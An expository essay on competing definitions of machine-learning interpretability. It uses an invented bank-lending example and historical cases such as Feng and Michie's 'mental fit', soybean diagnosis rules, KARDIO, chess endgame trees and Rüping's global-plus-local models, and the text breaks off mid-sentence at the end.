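# Mental fit and data fit: competing definitions of model interpretability

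## What interpretability could be a property of

In machine learning, a program builds a predictive model from examples. Researchers want these models to be accurate and also interpretable, meaning roughly that people can understand them. But researchers have not agreed on what interpretability is a property of. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that the field has no agreed definition. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for methods that explain AI systems, still defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations.

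A small invented example, a bank that lends money, is enough to show where the disagreement lies.

### Classifiers, training and testing

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains a few facts about the borrower, called features: whether they missed a payment in the year before applying, what share of their income went on debts, and how long they had held their job. Each record also contains the outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", called the label. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a rule that predicts a new applicant's label from their features. A rule that sorts cases into categories in this way is called a classifier.

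The classifier is the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as "any fixed function" that produces a prediction from an input. The function is fixed once training has set its adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Before training, the bank sets aside some of its records, say 2,000. The algorithm uses the other 8,000 to search for a model whose predictions match their labels. The bank then runs the model on the 2,000 reserved records and counts how often it is right. This test is needed because a model that memorised the training records would score perfectly on them but might do no better than guessing on other records. Researchers use "data fit" to mean the agreement between predictions and true answers, especially on new cases. They contrast it with "mental fit", a term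 Cao Feng and Donald Michie used in 1994 for how well a model suits human thought.

A bad model can still get a good test score. Christoph Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretability, describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs. The flaw did not lower its score on the test set, but someone who could see how the model worked might have noticed it.

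### What a reader sees

Some models are easy to put on paper. A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each branching point, or node, tests a condition, and each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. The bank's tree might look like this:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
  no  -> predict "repays"
  yes -> Do debts take more than 40% of income?
           no  -> predict "repays"
           yes -> predict "defaults"
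```

A rule list is a series of if-then-else statements in which the first condition that holds gives the prediction. The bank could write its tree as a rule list: if the applicant missed no payment in the past year, predict "repays"; else if debts take more than 40 percent of income, predict "defaults"; else predict "repays". Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that any tree can be written as a rule list by turning each path through it into a rule.

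The tree and the list give the same answer for every possible applicant, so they are two representations of one model. A representation is the form in which a person sees the model. A table with a row for each combination of answers would be another representation. The distinction between a model and its representation is central to a short survey by Bibal and Frénay (2016), *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, because people always judge a model through some representation, and a representation can mislead them. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite a finding that people without technical training take the feature at the top of a tree diagram to be the most important one. That would be a mistake with the bank's tree, because the bank could put the debt test on top and the missed payment below it without changing any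 prediction.

A neural network, by contrast, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A very small network for the bank, with three features, one layer of ten units and a single output unit, has 51 weights and constants. Large networks have billions. The bank can print all 51, and a patient person with a calculator can work through them. But there may be no single number that corresponds to a statement like "debts above 40 percent are risky".

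Many definitions rely on simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out what a model will predict for a given input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's tree easily meets this standard. But Lipton warns that the type of model does not determine how transparent it is, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulating one prediction is also different from understanding the whole model. A tree with ten tests on every path can have 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. A loan officer assessing one applicant needs only ten of those tests, but a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everybody needs all of them.

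### Three meanings of one sentence

Suppose the bank tells a regulator, "This model is interpretable." The bank could be describing the model's form. On this reading, the statement is true of the tree because the tree has only two tests, each with one condition, and it would be true even if nobody ever looked at the tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an influential definition of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where an interpretable model is usually one "constrained in model form". One such constraint is a limit on size. Another is monotonicity, which for the bank could mean that higher debts may never improve an applicant's prediction. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition can exist, because the useful constraints differ between domains. A short list of features helps with loan records, but a model that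 classified photographs by three or four pixels would be no easier to understand because of its small size. Gambhir and colleagues, writing about physics in 2026, also call interpretability "primarily a feature of the *form*" of the model.

The bank might instead mean that some person understands the model. The two definitions that researchers quote most readily are of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's definition of it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Both definitions are old by the field's standards but still in use. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* uses Miller's wording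 alongside a definition based on simulatability, the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result.

These definitions have different requirements. Miller's concerns the cause of a decision, so an applicant who learns "you missed a payment and your debts take 45 percent of your income" may satisfy it without seeing the rest of the tree. Predicting the model's results in general requires more than that explanation.

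They also don't specify who the human is. Sokol and Flach observe that a drawing of a shallow tree explains something only to a reader who can follow the branches and understands the features. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes between two problems a reader may have with a rule. A term may mean one thing to the reader and another in the model, or the rule may be too long for any human to process, as a rule with a thousand conditions would be even if it were well defined. Which terms are clear and how long a rule can be will depend on whether the reader is an engineer, a loan officer or a loan applicant.

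Finally, the bank may be talking about how it obtained the model: the algorithm, the records and the choices its staff made. Lipton's list of possible meanings of interpretability includes transparency "at the level of the training algorithm", or algorithmic transparency. Gambhir and colleagues don't strictly separate the model from its training, since they count the training procedure as part of the model's specification even though the model itself is a fixed function.

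A pair of trees in Rudin and colleagues shows why someone might keep the process apart from the result. Both trees classify the same small benchmark dataset, Monk 2. An older algorithm, CART, produced the first one. CART starts at the top, picks one split at a time, never goes back to repair a bad choice, and prunes the tree at the end. A newer algorithm, GOSDT, produced the second by looking for the tree with the lowest value of

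error on the training records + *C* × number of leaves,

where *C* is a number that the user picks. With *C* at 0.01, for example, an extra leaf improves the total only if it removes more than one percentage point of errors. To be sure of finding the best tree, the program has to rule out all the others, which it does by proving that no tree in some large family can beat the best one so far and then skipping the whole family.

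CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 75.74 percent of the training cases and 69.44 percent of the test cases correctly. GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 81.07 and 73.15 percent correctly. GOSDT, which uses the more elaborate search, produced the smaller and more accurate tree. Someone who cares about the form of the model will prefer GOSDT's tree, but someone who wants to retrace by hand how the algorithm chose each split may well prefer CART's.

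### A case where the answers differ

The bank's first tree doesn't force a choice about what interpretability is a property of, because it is short, it uses everyday terms, and a simple algorithm could have found it. Suppose the bank replaces it with this rule: "If revolving utilisation exceeds 0.85 and the file is thin, predict 'defaults'; otherwise predict 'repays'." Revolving utilisation is the share of a person's credit-card limits in use, and a thin file is a credit history too short for lenders to learn much from. The bank bought the rule from a contractor, whose program generated millions of candidate rules, partly at random, and ranked them with a large neural network. The program kept no log, so nobody can now reconstruct why this rule was selected over the others.

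In a hypothetical opposite case, a second bank scores applicants by adding up 2,000 items from their bank statements, such as "spent on groceries in March", each with its own weight. The bank calculates the weights with a textbook formula that always gives the same result for the same records.

| | Short rule in credit jargon | Score with 2,000 plainly named items |
|---|---|---|
| Is the form simple? | Yes | No |
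| Does a credit analyst grasp it? | Yes | Each item, but not the whole |
| Does an applicant grasp it? | Not without a glossary | Each item, but not the whole |
| Can anyone follow how the bank obtained it? | No | Yes |

Two people could argue for a long time about whether the short rule is interpretable while agreeing on every entry in its column.

### What would count as evidence

The choice between these meanings determines what the bank would have to show the regulator. If the claim is about form, the bank can report that the rule has two conditions, or that the tree has three leaves, without involving a human reader. Such numbers are heuristic measures, which are calculated from the model alone and used as a proxy for human understanding. They are easy to compute, and an algorithm can optimise them directly, as GOSDT does with the number of leaves.

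If the claim is about people, the bank needs a user-based measure, which means asking people for their opinion of the model or testing what they can do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several such tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. The right answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong, because the test measures the person's understanding of the model, not the model's accuracy. If the tree predicts "defaults" for someone who repaid, "defaults" is the correct answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. In a third test, people see pairs of explanations and choose the better one in each pair.

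Whether the rule counts as interpretable also depends on the test. Suppose a clerk at the first bank sees "revolving utilisation: 0.91" and "thin file: yes" on the screen. The clerk can apply the rule without knowing what either phrase means, and would score perfectly on a test of forward simulation, but could not explain why these facts should make a person less likely to repay. Sokol and Flach point out more generally that someone can replicate a transparent process without understanding it. A researcher who equates interpretability with simulatability would therefore call the rule interpretable for this clerk, while one who wants the reader to know what the rule is about would not.

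A claim about the learning process needs different evidence, such as a record of the data the bank used and the choices its staff made, a second training run that gives the same result, or a proof that the algorithm always reaches a single solution. The regulator could not get this evidence from a count of conditions or a quiz for applicants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a rule for researchers: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." Researchers can rely on counts when they improve a type of model by some fixed definition, but if they claim to help people in a particular application, they should test people on the real task or one close to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that counts are most appropriate once someone has shown, with human subjects, that people understand that type of model.

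That condition bears on several definitions that combine a model's form with a person's understanding. Rudin and colleagues, for example, define an interpretable model as one that obeys "a domain-specific set of constraints" meant to make the model, its predictions or the data easier for humans to understand. Anyone can see from the bank's tree whether it obeys a limit of three leaves, but the bank would have to ask applicants whether that limit makes the tree easier for them to understand.

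## Feng and Michie's "mental fit"

Feng and Michie had already combined a model's form with a person's understanding of it in their 1994 chapter "Machine Learning of Rules and Trees". The chapter is from a book on StatLog, a project that compared machine-learning, statistical and neural-network algorithms on the same datasets. Such comparisons mostly favor algorithms with good data fit. Feng and Michie open their chapter with a second property, mental fit, which they consider just as important.

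### From prediction to concepts

Feng and Michie's argument starts with the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues, who wrote in 1984 that classifications derived from data have two purposes, predicting future cases accurately and understanding how the outcome depends on the measured variables. The bank in the loan example could serve the second purpose by finding out that missed payments matter more than time in a job, and still make its predictions with a formula that nobody reads.

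Feng and Michie say that machine learning takes the second purpose "one step further". It requires classifiers to be explicit concepts, meaning "expressions in symbolic form meaningful to humans and evaluable in the head". For example, a loan officer should be able to learn the bank's rule and apply it to the next applicant without a computer.

A model can meet one of this definition's two conditions without meeting the other. A clerk who doesn't know credit jargon can evaluate the bank's rule, but its terms aren't meaningful to them. The items in the 2,000-item score are meaningful, but nobody can add them up in their head.

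Both conditions come from Michie's earlier work on expert systems, which are programs that give advice using a store of rules. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) describes how his laboratory built them. An expert supplied examples of decisions, a program inferred general rules from them, and the expert looked at the rules on a screen. Michie wanted to know whether the rules made sense to the expert and whether she could "mentally check them". If not, the expert edited the rules or supplied more examples. Michie did not count a program as an expert system if it made good decisions but couldn't explain them in the expert's terms, even though it might be valuable software.

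In 1994 Feng and Michie made much the same demand of machine learning as a whole. They write that classifiers, however accurate, "are not ordinarily acceptable in the absence of mental fit". They also say this demand favours logical combinations of features, built with "and", "or" and "if-then", over arithmetical ones. That preference depends on a guess about what people find easy, and some arithmetic is easy too. Almost anyone can work out in their head a score that gives one point for a missed payment and one for high debts.

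### The soybean rules

Feng and Michie's main example is a system for diagnosing soybean diseases. Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in a reprint of their 1980 paper, explain that developers of expert systems at the time relied entirely on writing down what experts knew, which took a lot of time and effort. Michalski and Chilausky compared this method with induction from examples.

The induction program, AQ11, received 290 records of diseased plants. Each record gave 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves, along with a confirmed diagnosis of one of 15 diseases. One of the induced rules, in Feng and Michie's English version, gives the diagnosis "charcoal rot" if leaf malformation is absent, the stem is abnormal and its internal discoloration is black. The researchers then used about 340 new cases to compare the induced rules with rules they had written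 from plant pathologists' descriptions of their own diagnostic methods.

Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983) that the induced rules gave a correct first diagnosis in 97.6 percent of 340 cases, compared with 71.8 percent for the experts' rules. The system could also offer alternative diagnoses. If correct alternatives are counted, the figures rise to 100 and 96.9 percent, so the experts' rules usually included the right disease but often did not rank it first.

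Michie's article gives different numbers, which he takes from a 1976 account of the work. In that account, Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, wrote rules that scored 83 percent on 376 new cases, while the induced rules scored over 99 percent. Jacobsen then reworked his rules and raised their score to 93 percent. Marion Edwards explains the different case counts in a note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on to a public data archive in *Soybean data explanation*. The full data covered 19 diseases, with 307 training and 376 test cases, and the 1980 paper left out four of the diseases. Edwards also tried to reproduce some of the results for the experts' rules by hand and could not. But she concluded that the public copy of the data had at least one attribute coded backwards, so her failure is weak evidence against the original results.

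The results do not purely compare people with a machine, because plant pathologists had made the diagnoses in the training examples. The researchers also used a different scoring method for each set of rules, choosing by experiment the one that worked best.

The scoring matters for mental fit too. One of the induced rules, for a disease called purple seed stain, has two alternative parts, with eight conditions in the first and three in the second. The program did not simply check whether all the conditions in a part held. It gave each condition a degree of evidence between 0 and 1, averaged the degrees within each part, and combined the two averages *a* and *b* with the formula

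*a* + *b* − *ab*.

A plant that met six of the eight conditions and two of the three would score 0.75 + 0.67 − 0.50, or about 0.92. The program repeated this for the other diseases and ranked the results. A pathologist can read every condition in the rule, but the accuracy figures depend on this arithmetic, which few people could do in their heads for 15 diseases.

The second part of the rule is also a strange description of purple seed stain. It requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, but doesn't mention the colour purple. Such a rule can still be accurate if the other diseases in the data rarely produce that combination.

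Feng and Michie argue that the rules had mental fit because the pathologist, Jacobsen, found them meaningful enough to adopt in place of his own. This is better evidence than a count of conditions, because an expert chose to use the rules in his own work. But it concerns one person, and Jacobsen adopted the rules only after he had seen them beat his own and had failed to catch up. We can't tell how much his decision reflected his understanding of the rules and how much it reflected his respect for their accuracy. Readers can also miss redundancy in such rules. In *Simple data mining examples and datasets*, Chakrabarti (2009) prints two induced rules for another soybean disease that differ in a single condition: one requires a normal leaf and the other requires that leaf malformation be absent. A normal leaf is never malformed, so the second rule covers every case that the first does, and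 the first is redundant. Chakrabarti comments that this is not apparent from a casual reading.

### KARDIO and insight into causes

Feng and Michie's second case is KARDIO, a program that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Bratko, Mozetic and Lavrac (1989), in *Kardio*, describe building it from a qualitative model of the heart, which represents the heart's workings in logical statements instead of numerical equations. They used the model to simulate heart disorders, singly and in combination, and to derive the ECGs that each would produce. This gave them more than 140,000 ECG descriptions for over 2,400 disorders, which a learning program then compressed into rules. According to Feng and Michie, people supplied the basic descriptive terms but wrote none of the rules.

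Feng and Michie compare KARDIO with commercial ECG systems built by statistical methods, which had accuracies of 80 to 90 percent. They say that KARDIO scores higher because it can be wrong only if the heart model has flaws, and that none had come to light. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the examples came from the model, so reproducing them perfectly shows only that the rules agree with the model. The rules' accuracy on patients depends on the model being right, and cardiologists did not unanimously agree that it was.

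Feng and Michie are less interested in differences in accuracy than in KARDIO's ability to support its decisions "with insight into causes". They write that the statistical systems cannot do this, and that KARDIO can because of the way its developers constructed it. In *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine*, Lavrac and Mozetic distinguish surface knowledge, such as an association between a symptom and a disease, from deep knowledge. The soybean rules are surface knowledge, since a pathologist can follow the rule for charcoal rot without learning why the disease blackens the stem. KARDIO's rules rest on a model of why a disorder produces a certain tracing.

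This stretches the definition. An ECG rule would be just as easy to evaluate mentally if a program had induced it from hospital records without a heart model. If KARDIO has better mental fit because of its causal model, then mental fit depends partly on where a rule came from, so a reader can't judge it from the rule alone.

### A mammal recogniser, as rules and as a tree

To show how programs produce such concepts, Feng and Michie build a classifier that recognises mammals from nine attributes. They start with one example and turn it into a rule that mentions all nine of its attributes, including that it has hair and lungs, has no tail, can fly and is viviparous (bears live young). This rule is so specific that it probably covers only bats.

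The algorithm then makes the rule more general. It tries dropping each attribute, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on. It discards any shortened rule that covers an animal that is not a mammal. At the end, it keeps the shortest remaining rules. Here that is a rule with one condition: if the skin covering is hair, the animal is a mammal.

Whales don't have hair in this data, so the algorithm starts again from a naked, legless, warm-blooded animal. One short rule it finds is "viviparous and warm-blooded", which covers nearly all mammals but misses the platypus and the spiny anteaters because they lay eggs. Another, "naked and viviparous", covers far fewer animals but combines well with the earlier rule about hair. Under the combined rule, an animal is a mammal if it has hair, or if it is naked and viviparous. This includes the egg-laying mammals because they have hair.

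The same classifier can take the form of a tree:

```
Skin covering?
  hair      -> MAMMAL
  feathers  -> NOT-MAMMAL
  scales    -> NOT-MAMMAL
  none      -> Viviparous?
                 yes -> MAMMAL
                 no  -> NOT-MAMMAL
```

Feng and Michie call a tree like this fully linear. At each test, at most one answer leads to another test, and all the others lead straight to a prediction. Feng and Michie say trees should be "as small and as linear as possible" if they are to mean something to the user.

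Mental fit is not the only reason to prefer small trees. Breiman and colleagues found that as a tree grows, its error on new cases falls quickly, stays nearly flat over a long range of sizes, and then slowly rises. Feng and Michie conclude that simplifying a tree a lot often reduces accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improves it. They describe a demonstration by Ross Quinlan, who developed several tree-learning algorithms. He generated random data in which 75 percent of cases belonged to the class "no", regardless of their attributes. His program grew a tree of 119 nodes that was wrong on more than 35 percent of the test cases. A tree with no tests, which always predicts "no", would be wrong on only 25 percent. The big tree in effect guessed "no" three quarters of the time and "yes" one quarter of the time, so its expected error was 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 percent.

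Linearity is harder to justify. A plausible reason for it is that a person can read a linear tree from top to bottom as a list of exceptions, without remembering branches to come back to. But it can make individual predictions slower. With seven yes-or-no tests, a balanced tree classifies every case after three, while a linear tree may need all seven. So a linear tree could be easier to understand as a whole but harder to use on cases that need many tests, and "evaluable in the head" doesn't specify which matters more.

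Feng and Michie present their advice on size and linearity as something people have "found empirically". They cite a 1988 paper by Arbab and Michie for ways to measure linearity and for an algorithm that favours linear trees, but they describe no experiment in which people read trees of different shapes. By then, Michie had mostly reported experience with experts who couldn't read large trees. *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, which Michie published in 1995, mentions experiments that come closer to a test. In them, the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes Michie compared rules that sorted drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound. The number of symbols in a rule broadly correlated with how complex people thought it was and how long they took to apply it. These experiments were unpublished and still in progress, and they concerned the length of logical rules, not the shape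 of trees. Controlled tests of tree size with groups of readers came later.

### Chess trees that nobody could read

Much of the experience behind mental fit came from chess. Michie had used the phrase "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow, which demand no more memory or calculation than a human mind can manage. Chess endgames, with only a few pieces left, offered good examples of programs outside that range. A computer can work backwards through every position in an endgame and store the result of each in a table, but the table may have millions of entries, too many to memorise. A program that searches through possible moves needs little memory but does far more calculation than a player could. Michie hoped that induction could reduce the tables to compact, explanatory rules.

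Quinlan worked on endgames in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. His program had to recognise positions in which the rook's side could make a move that, whatever the reply, let it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn. According to Michie's 1985 article, chess masters needed up to half a minute for such a position and occasionally got it wrong. From 715 examples described by 49 attributes, the program induced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the best search program that Quinlan could write by hand, and ran five times faster. But when the researchers showed the tree to a chess master, it was "completely opaque". Michie writes that the master couldn't make sense of even parts of it. Michie's laboratory had the same problem with other chess material, and industrial colleagues had it with fault-finding for circuit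 boards. Michie thought that users could tolerate such a black box in some applications, but not in the control software of a nuclear power station.

Michie favoured a remedy called structured induction, which Alen Shapiro helped to originate. Shapiro studied 209,718 positions in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and rook. Ordinary induction produced a single tree of 83 nodes, which Michie calls "an end-game theory for Martians". For the structured version, Shapiro showed positions to a chess master and asked what he would need to know to judge each one. The master's answers supplied eight intermediate concepts, which he named himself. He couldn't say exactly how he applied them, so the program induced a separate small tree for each concept from examples.

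The result had four levels. At the top level, White wins if it can safely capture the black rook, or if none of four obstacles is present: a simple delay to queening the pawn, Black control of the queening square, a stalemated white king, or a good delayed "skewer" threat, in which an attack on one piece exposes another behind it. The program could check some of these directly, but the delay and the skewer had their own trees, which a reader could consult for detail.

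Structured induction addresses both halves of the definition. The master's names give the parts meaning, and each part is small enough to work through. Counting all the nodes would not capture this, because the reader is helped by how the theory divides them up. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt they were dealing with a mind that knew more about the endgame than they did, but he gives no test of what the specialists could do after reading the rules. The method also required an expert's time over long periods, and Michie compares getting that time to making water flow uphill.

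Another chess example in the 1995 paper shows that a model can have better data fit but worse mental fit. The task was to decide whether a placement of two kings and a rook was illegal. Trees that used only the raw board coordinates did no better than always guessing "legal", which was right 67 percent of the time. When Michie and Michael Bain added 15 attributes, each the difference between two coordinates, the trees classified about 98 percent of new cases correctly, but they had 40 to 50 nodes and were hard to read. A program that learned rules in a more expressive logical language from fewer examples was at most 91 percent accurate, but Michie found its theories short and clear. By Feng and Michie's standard, these less accurate theories were the better product of machine learning.

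### Bloomfield's objection

Some years before the StatLog chapter, Brian Bloomfield of the Open University questioned how much an expert's approval of a rule is worth. Developers who used induction knew that many different rules can fit the same examples, so they required that an expert find the rules intelligible and plausible. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield argues that this is a weak safeguard against bad rules. An expert may find a rule reasonable without using it in practice, and a plausible rule may still be invalid. Experts who take part in such a project adopt its assumptions and may say what the developers want to hear. If experts rely on intuition instead of rules, as some philosophers held, their sense that a rule is plausible may be worth very little.

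Bloomfield illustrates the problem using Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program. He gave it the *X* and *Y* coordinates of ten points, each labelled according to whether it lay on the line *X* = *Y*. The program produced a tree of tests on the coordinates, which divided the plane into blocks of "yes" and "no", but it did not find the rule "if *X* equals *Y*, then yes". A person could follow such a tree and understand each test, yet still miss the simple idea that explains the data.

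Bratko and Michie replied in the same journal issue with *Some comments on rule induction*. They argued that a rule can express only what its language allows, whether a person or a program writes it. The program could have used "*X* equals *Y*" if the user had supplied it as an attribute. Bloomfield had doubted that experts who can't explain their own decisions can supply good examples. Bratko and Michie answered that experts had regularly been found to do so, and cited the 83 and 99 percent from the soybean study. They added that, in their experience of practical projects, induction had often been faster and more accurate than interviews. Michie disclosed that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

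Bloomfield complained in a rejoinder, *More comments on rule induction*, that they had answered only three of his seven concerns and avoided the philosophical ones. He was right that they had not answered the main one, which was whether an expert's approval of a rule shows that it captures real knowledge. High accuracy on new cases shows only that the rule predicts well. He added that an interviewer can press an expert for reasons and build causal knowledge into handwritten rules, while a program is given only examples.

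One of the soybean rules supports his point. Edwards noticed that the experts' rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower rainfall. The public data agreed with the induced rule, but a second set of cases she got from Michalski's group agreed with the experts. She couldn't determine which was right. The two versions are equally easy to read and evaluate mentally, but at least one is wrong about the disease.

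This doesn't refute Feng and Michie, who never say that a rule with mental fit must be true. They want data fit as well. But they also call the products of machine learning "knowledge", and a rule can have both kinds of fit without being knowledge. Bloomfield advised using induction where deeper knowledge of the subject can back up the surface plausibility of the rules. KARDIO has a model of the heart behind it, so it meets that condition if the model is sound.

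### Whose head?

Feng and Michie define mental fit by what people can do, but they treat it as a property of expressions. They ask whether a rule or tree is meaningful and evaluable, and their practical advice concerns its size and shape. This makes the idea usable, because an algorithm can search for small, linear trees without consulting anyone. It also leaves open who the person is. The "humans" in their examples are a plant pathologist and cardiologists, while a farmer might not know what a canker lesion is. They also don't say how many conditions a person should be able to evaluate mentally, or how often the person has to get the answer right.

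A researcher could fill these gaps by choosing a group of readers and testing the second condition with a forward-simulation test, taken without pencil and paper. Testing the first would require asking them what the terms mean and why the conditions matter. Michie had moved towards tests on people in 1988, with criteria for learning that considered what a person can do after studying a program's results.

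StatLog did not attempt this. Feng and Michie warn that the project had not always used its algorithms with Breiman's second purpose in mind, and that in those places the book uses "machine learning" "by courtesy and convenience only". By their account, an algorithm could therefore do well in StatLog's accuracy comparisons even if it produced a tree that nobody could use without a computer.

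## Counting accuracy as part of interpretability

Feng and Michie wanted models to have both mental fit and data fit, but they treated the two as separate properties. Some years later Ursula Sondhauss and Claus Weihs, two statisticians at the University of Dortmund, proposed that interpretability consists of both. On their view, a rule that everyone can follow but that often gives wrong answers falls short on interpretability as well as accuracy.

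Sondhauss and Weihs came to interpretability through economics. Their 2000 paper, *Business phase classification and prediction*, discussed methods for classifying phases of the German business cycle from 13 economic variables. They complained that people often rank such methods by accuracy alone because it is easiest to measure, even though they may also want to know how the variables relate to the phases. At this stage they believed that no accepted general formalisation of interpretability existed and nobody really needed one. They preferred to identify typical ways of interpreting a rule and rate methods on each, depending on the problem and the audience.

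A year later, Weihs and Sondhauss changed their approach in a report, *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection* (2001), which they published as a book chapter in 2003. The chapter derives a general criterion for the interpretability of partitions. A partition is the way a classification rule divides all possible cases into regions, one for each class. If the bank used only two features, it could plot every possible applicant as a point on a sheet of paper and shade the area where its rule predicts "defaults". Weihs and Sondhauss define a partition's interpretability as a combination of its comprehensibility (mental fit) and its reliability (data fit).

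### Prototypes and their reliability

A drawing works for two features but not for many. Support vector machines, for example, can separate classes with curved boundaries. In *Classification Rules in Standardized Partition Spaces*, a thesis from the same Dortmund research centre, Garczarek (2002) writes that people typically can't imagine the shape of these boundaries in more than three dimensions.

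Weihs and Sondhauss introduce prototypes to make partitions easier to comprehend. In machine learning, a prototype is usually a case that resembles many others. Rüping (2006) argues in *Learning Interpretable Models* that such cases help because experts can often explain a single case very well, since they know more about it than the data record contains. The same experts may be unable to interpret a constructed quantity like 0.5 × blood pressure − 1.2 × heart rate.

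For the bank, a prototype of the "defaults" region might be an applicant who has missed two payments, spends half their income on debts and started their job last month. This person is easy for a loan officer to remember. But if only 55 of every 100 similar applicants default, the officer could understand the prototype and still be wrong about nearly half of them. Weihs and Sondhauss therefore use the reliability of prototypes as their measure of data fit.

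Garczarek found a similar problem with the scores that classifiers calculate. Many classifiers give each case a score for every class and then choose the class with the highest one, but higher scores don't necessarily mean that a classifier is more accurate. Garczarek tested this on simulated data from three known distributions, which let her work out the best possible rule. That rule's assignments to the three classes were right 100, 67 and 83 percent of the time. A neural network did equally well, while quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, was right only 90, 50 and 77 percent of the time. But after a common conversion that makes the scores for each case add up to one, the network's scores were bunched near the middle, so it looked less certain than quadratic discriminant analysis even though it made fewer mistakes.

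Garczarek solves this by rescaling the scores using a test set. Within each region, the average score for the chosen class should match the proportion of cases that the rule gets right, and the cases should stay in the same order. A reader can then take an average score of 0.8 in a region to mean that about eight in ten decisions there are correct. This reliability is more useful to a reader than an overall error rate, because it concerns the scores the reader sees.

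### Seven dimensions

According to Bibal and Frénay, Weihs and Sondhauss also propose a maximum of seven dimensions. The number comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Rüping summarises its result as a limit of about seven "cognitive entities" that a person can deal with at once.

Rüping warns that these entities are different from the features in a dataset. A doctor may combine symptoms, measurements and background knowledge into one illness and reason about it as a single entity. A limit of seven features could therefore be too strict for an expert, but it could also be too generous. Rüping cites research showing that people have serious trouble estimating how closely more than two variables are related, and Garczarek puts the limit for picturing curved boundaries at three. Seven features are manageable in a score that adds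 a point for each, but much less so if each one's effect depends on the other six.

Bibal and Frénay also take a method for choosing a model from Weihs and Sondhauss. The first step is to find the type of representation that a particular group of users understands best. The second is to choose the most accurate type of model that this representation can show. If the bank's loan officers understood rule lists best, the bank would look for the most accurate rule list, even if a neural network were slightly more accurate.

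This order stops the bank from giving up readability for a small gain in accuracy. But even the most accurate rule list might not be accurate enough. It might have 300 rules, which would be too many for the officers to read, so the bank also needs a limit on size.

### Rüping's trivial hypothesis

Rüping argues for considering accuracy because one can always produce a "trivial, easily understandable hypothesis without any connection to the data". For example, the bank could predict that everybody repays. No model is easier to understand, so this one would always be the best choice if understandability were the only goal. Rüping concludes that a model's interpretability is meaningful only in relation to how valid the model is.

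Rüping names efficiency as a third goal, alongside understandability and accuracy. Bibal and Frénay take this to mean the time available to a user to grasp the model, but Rüping is mostly concerned that the algorithm be fast enough for a user to try out different models and inspect them. Finding the simplest adequate model can be extremely slow. For example, finding the smallest set of rules that covers a set of examples is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

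### A simple model with marked exceptions

Rüping's proposal for reconciling the goals starts from the observation that a simple model often does reasonably well, and that most of the work goes into improving it further. He therefore splits the model into a global model, which people can read, and several local models, which replace it in small regions called local patterns. People need to understand the global model and the descriptions of the regions, but not the local models.

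The bank could use its two-test tree as the global model and choose "self-employed for less than a year" as a local pattern. It would use a neural network for applicants who fit that pattern and the tree for everyone else. A loan officer would then know how the system evaluates most applicants and which ones it might treat differently.

In Rüping's definition, each case *x* has a label *y*, which is either −1 or 1. The user chooses a set *H*<sub>G</sub> of possible global models and a set *H*<sub>P</sub> of possible regions, both of which the user finds understandable. A third set, *H*<sub>L</sub>, contains the possible local models, and here accuracy is what counts. The finished model *f* consists of

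- a global model *f*<sub>G</sub> from *H*<sub>G</sub>,
- *k* regions *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>k</sub> from *H*<sub>P</sub>, and
- a local model from *H*<sub>L</sub> for each region.

The regions must also be small enough that

*P*(*C*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *C*<sub>k</sub>) < *τ*.

The left side is the probability that a new case falls into at least one region. The user sets *τ*, which must be below 0.5. With *τ* = 0.05, the global model makes the decision in more than 95 percent of cases.

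This limit also caps how misleading the simple model can be. The global model's predictions can differ from the full model's only inside the regions, so the global model's error rate is less than the full model's error rate plus *τ*. If the full model is wrong 8 percent of the time and *τ* is 0.05, the tree on its own would be wrong less than 13 percent of the time. A bank that trained a simple tree and a neural network separately would have no such guarantee, because their predictions could differ for anyone.

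Rüping then defines two optimisation problems. In the first, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that respects the user's choices:

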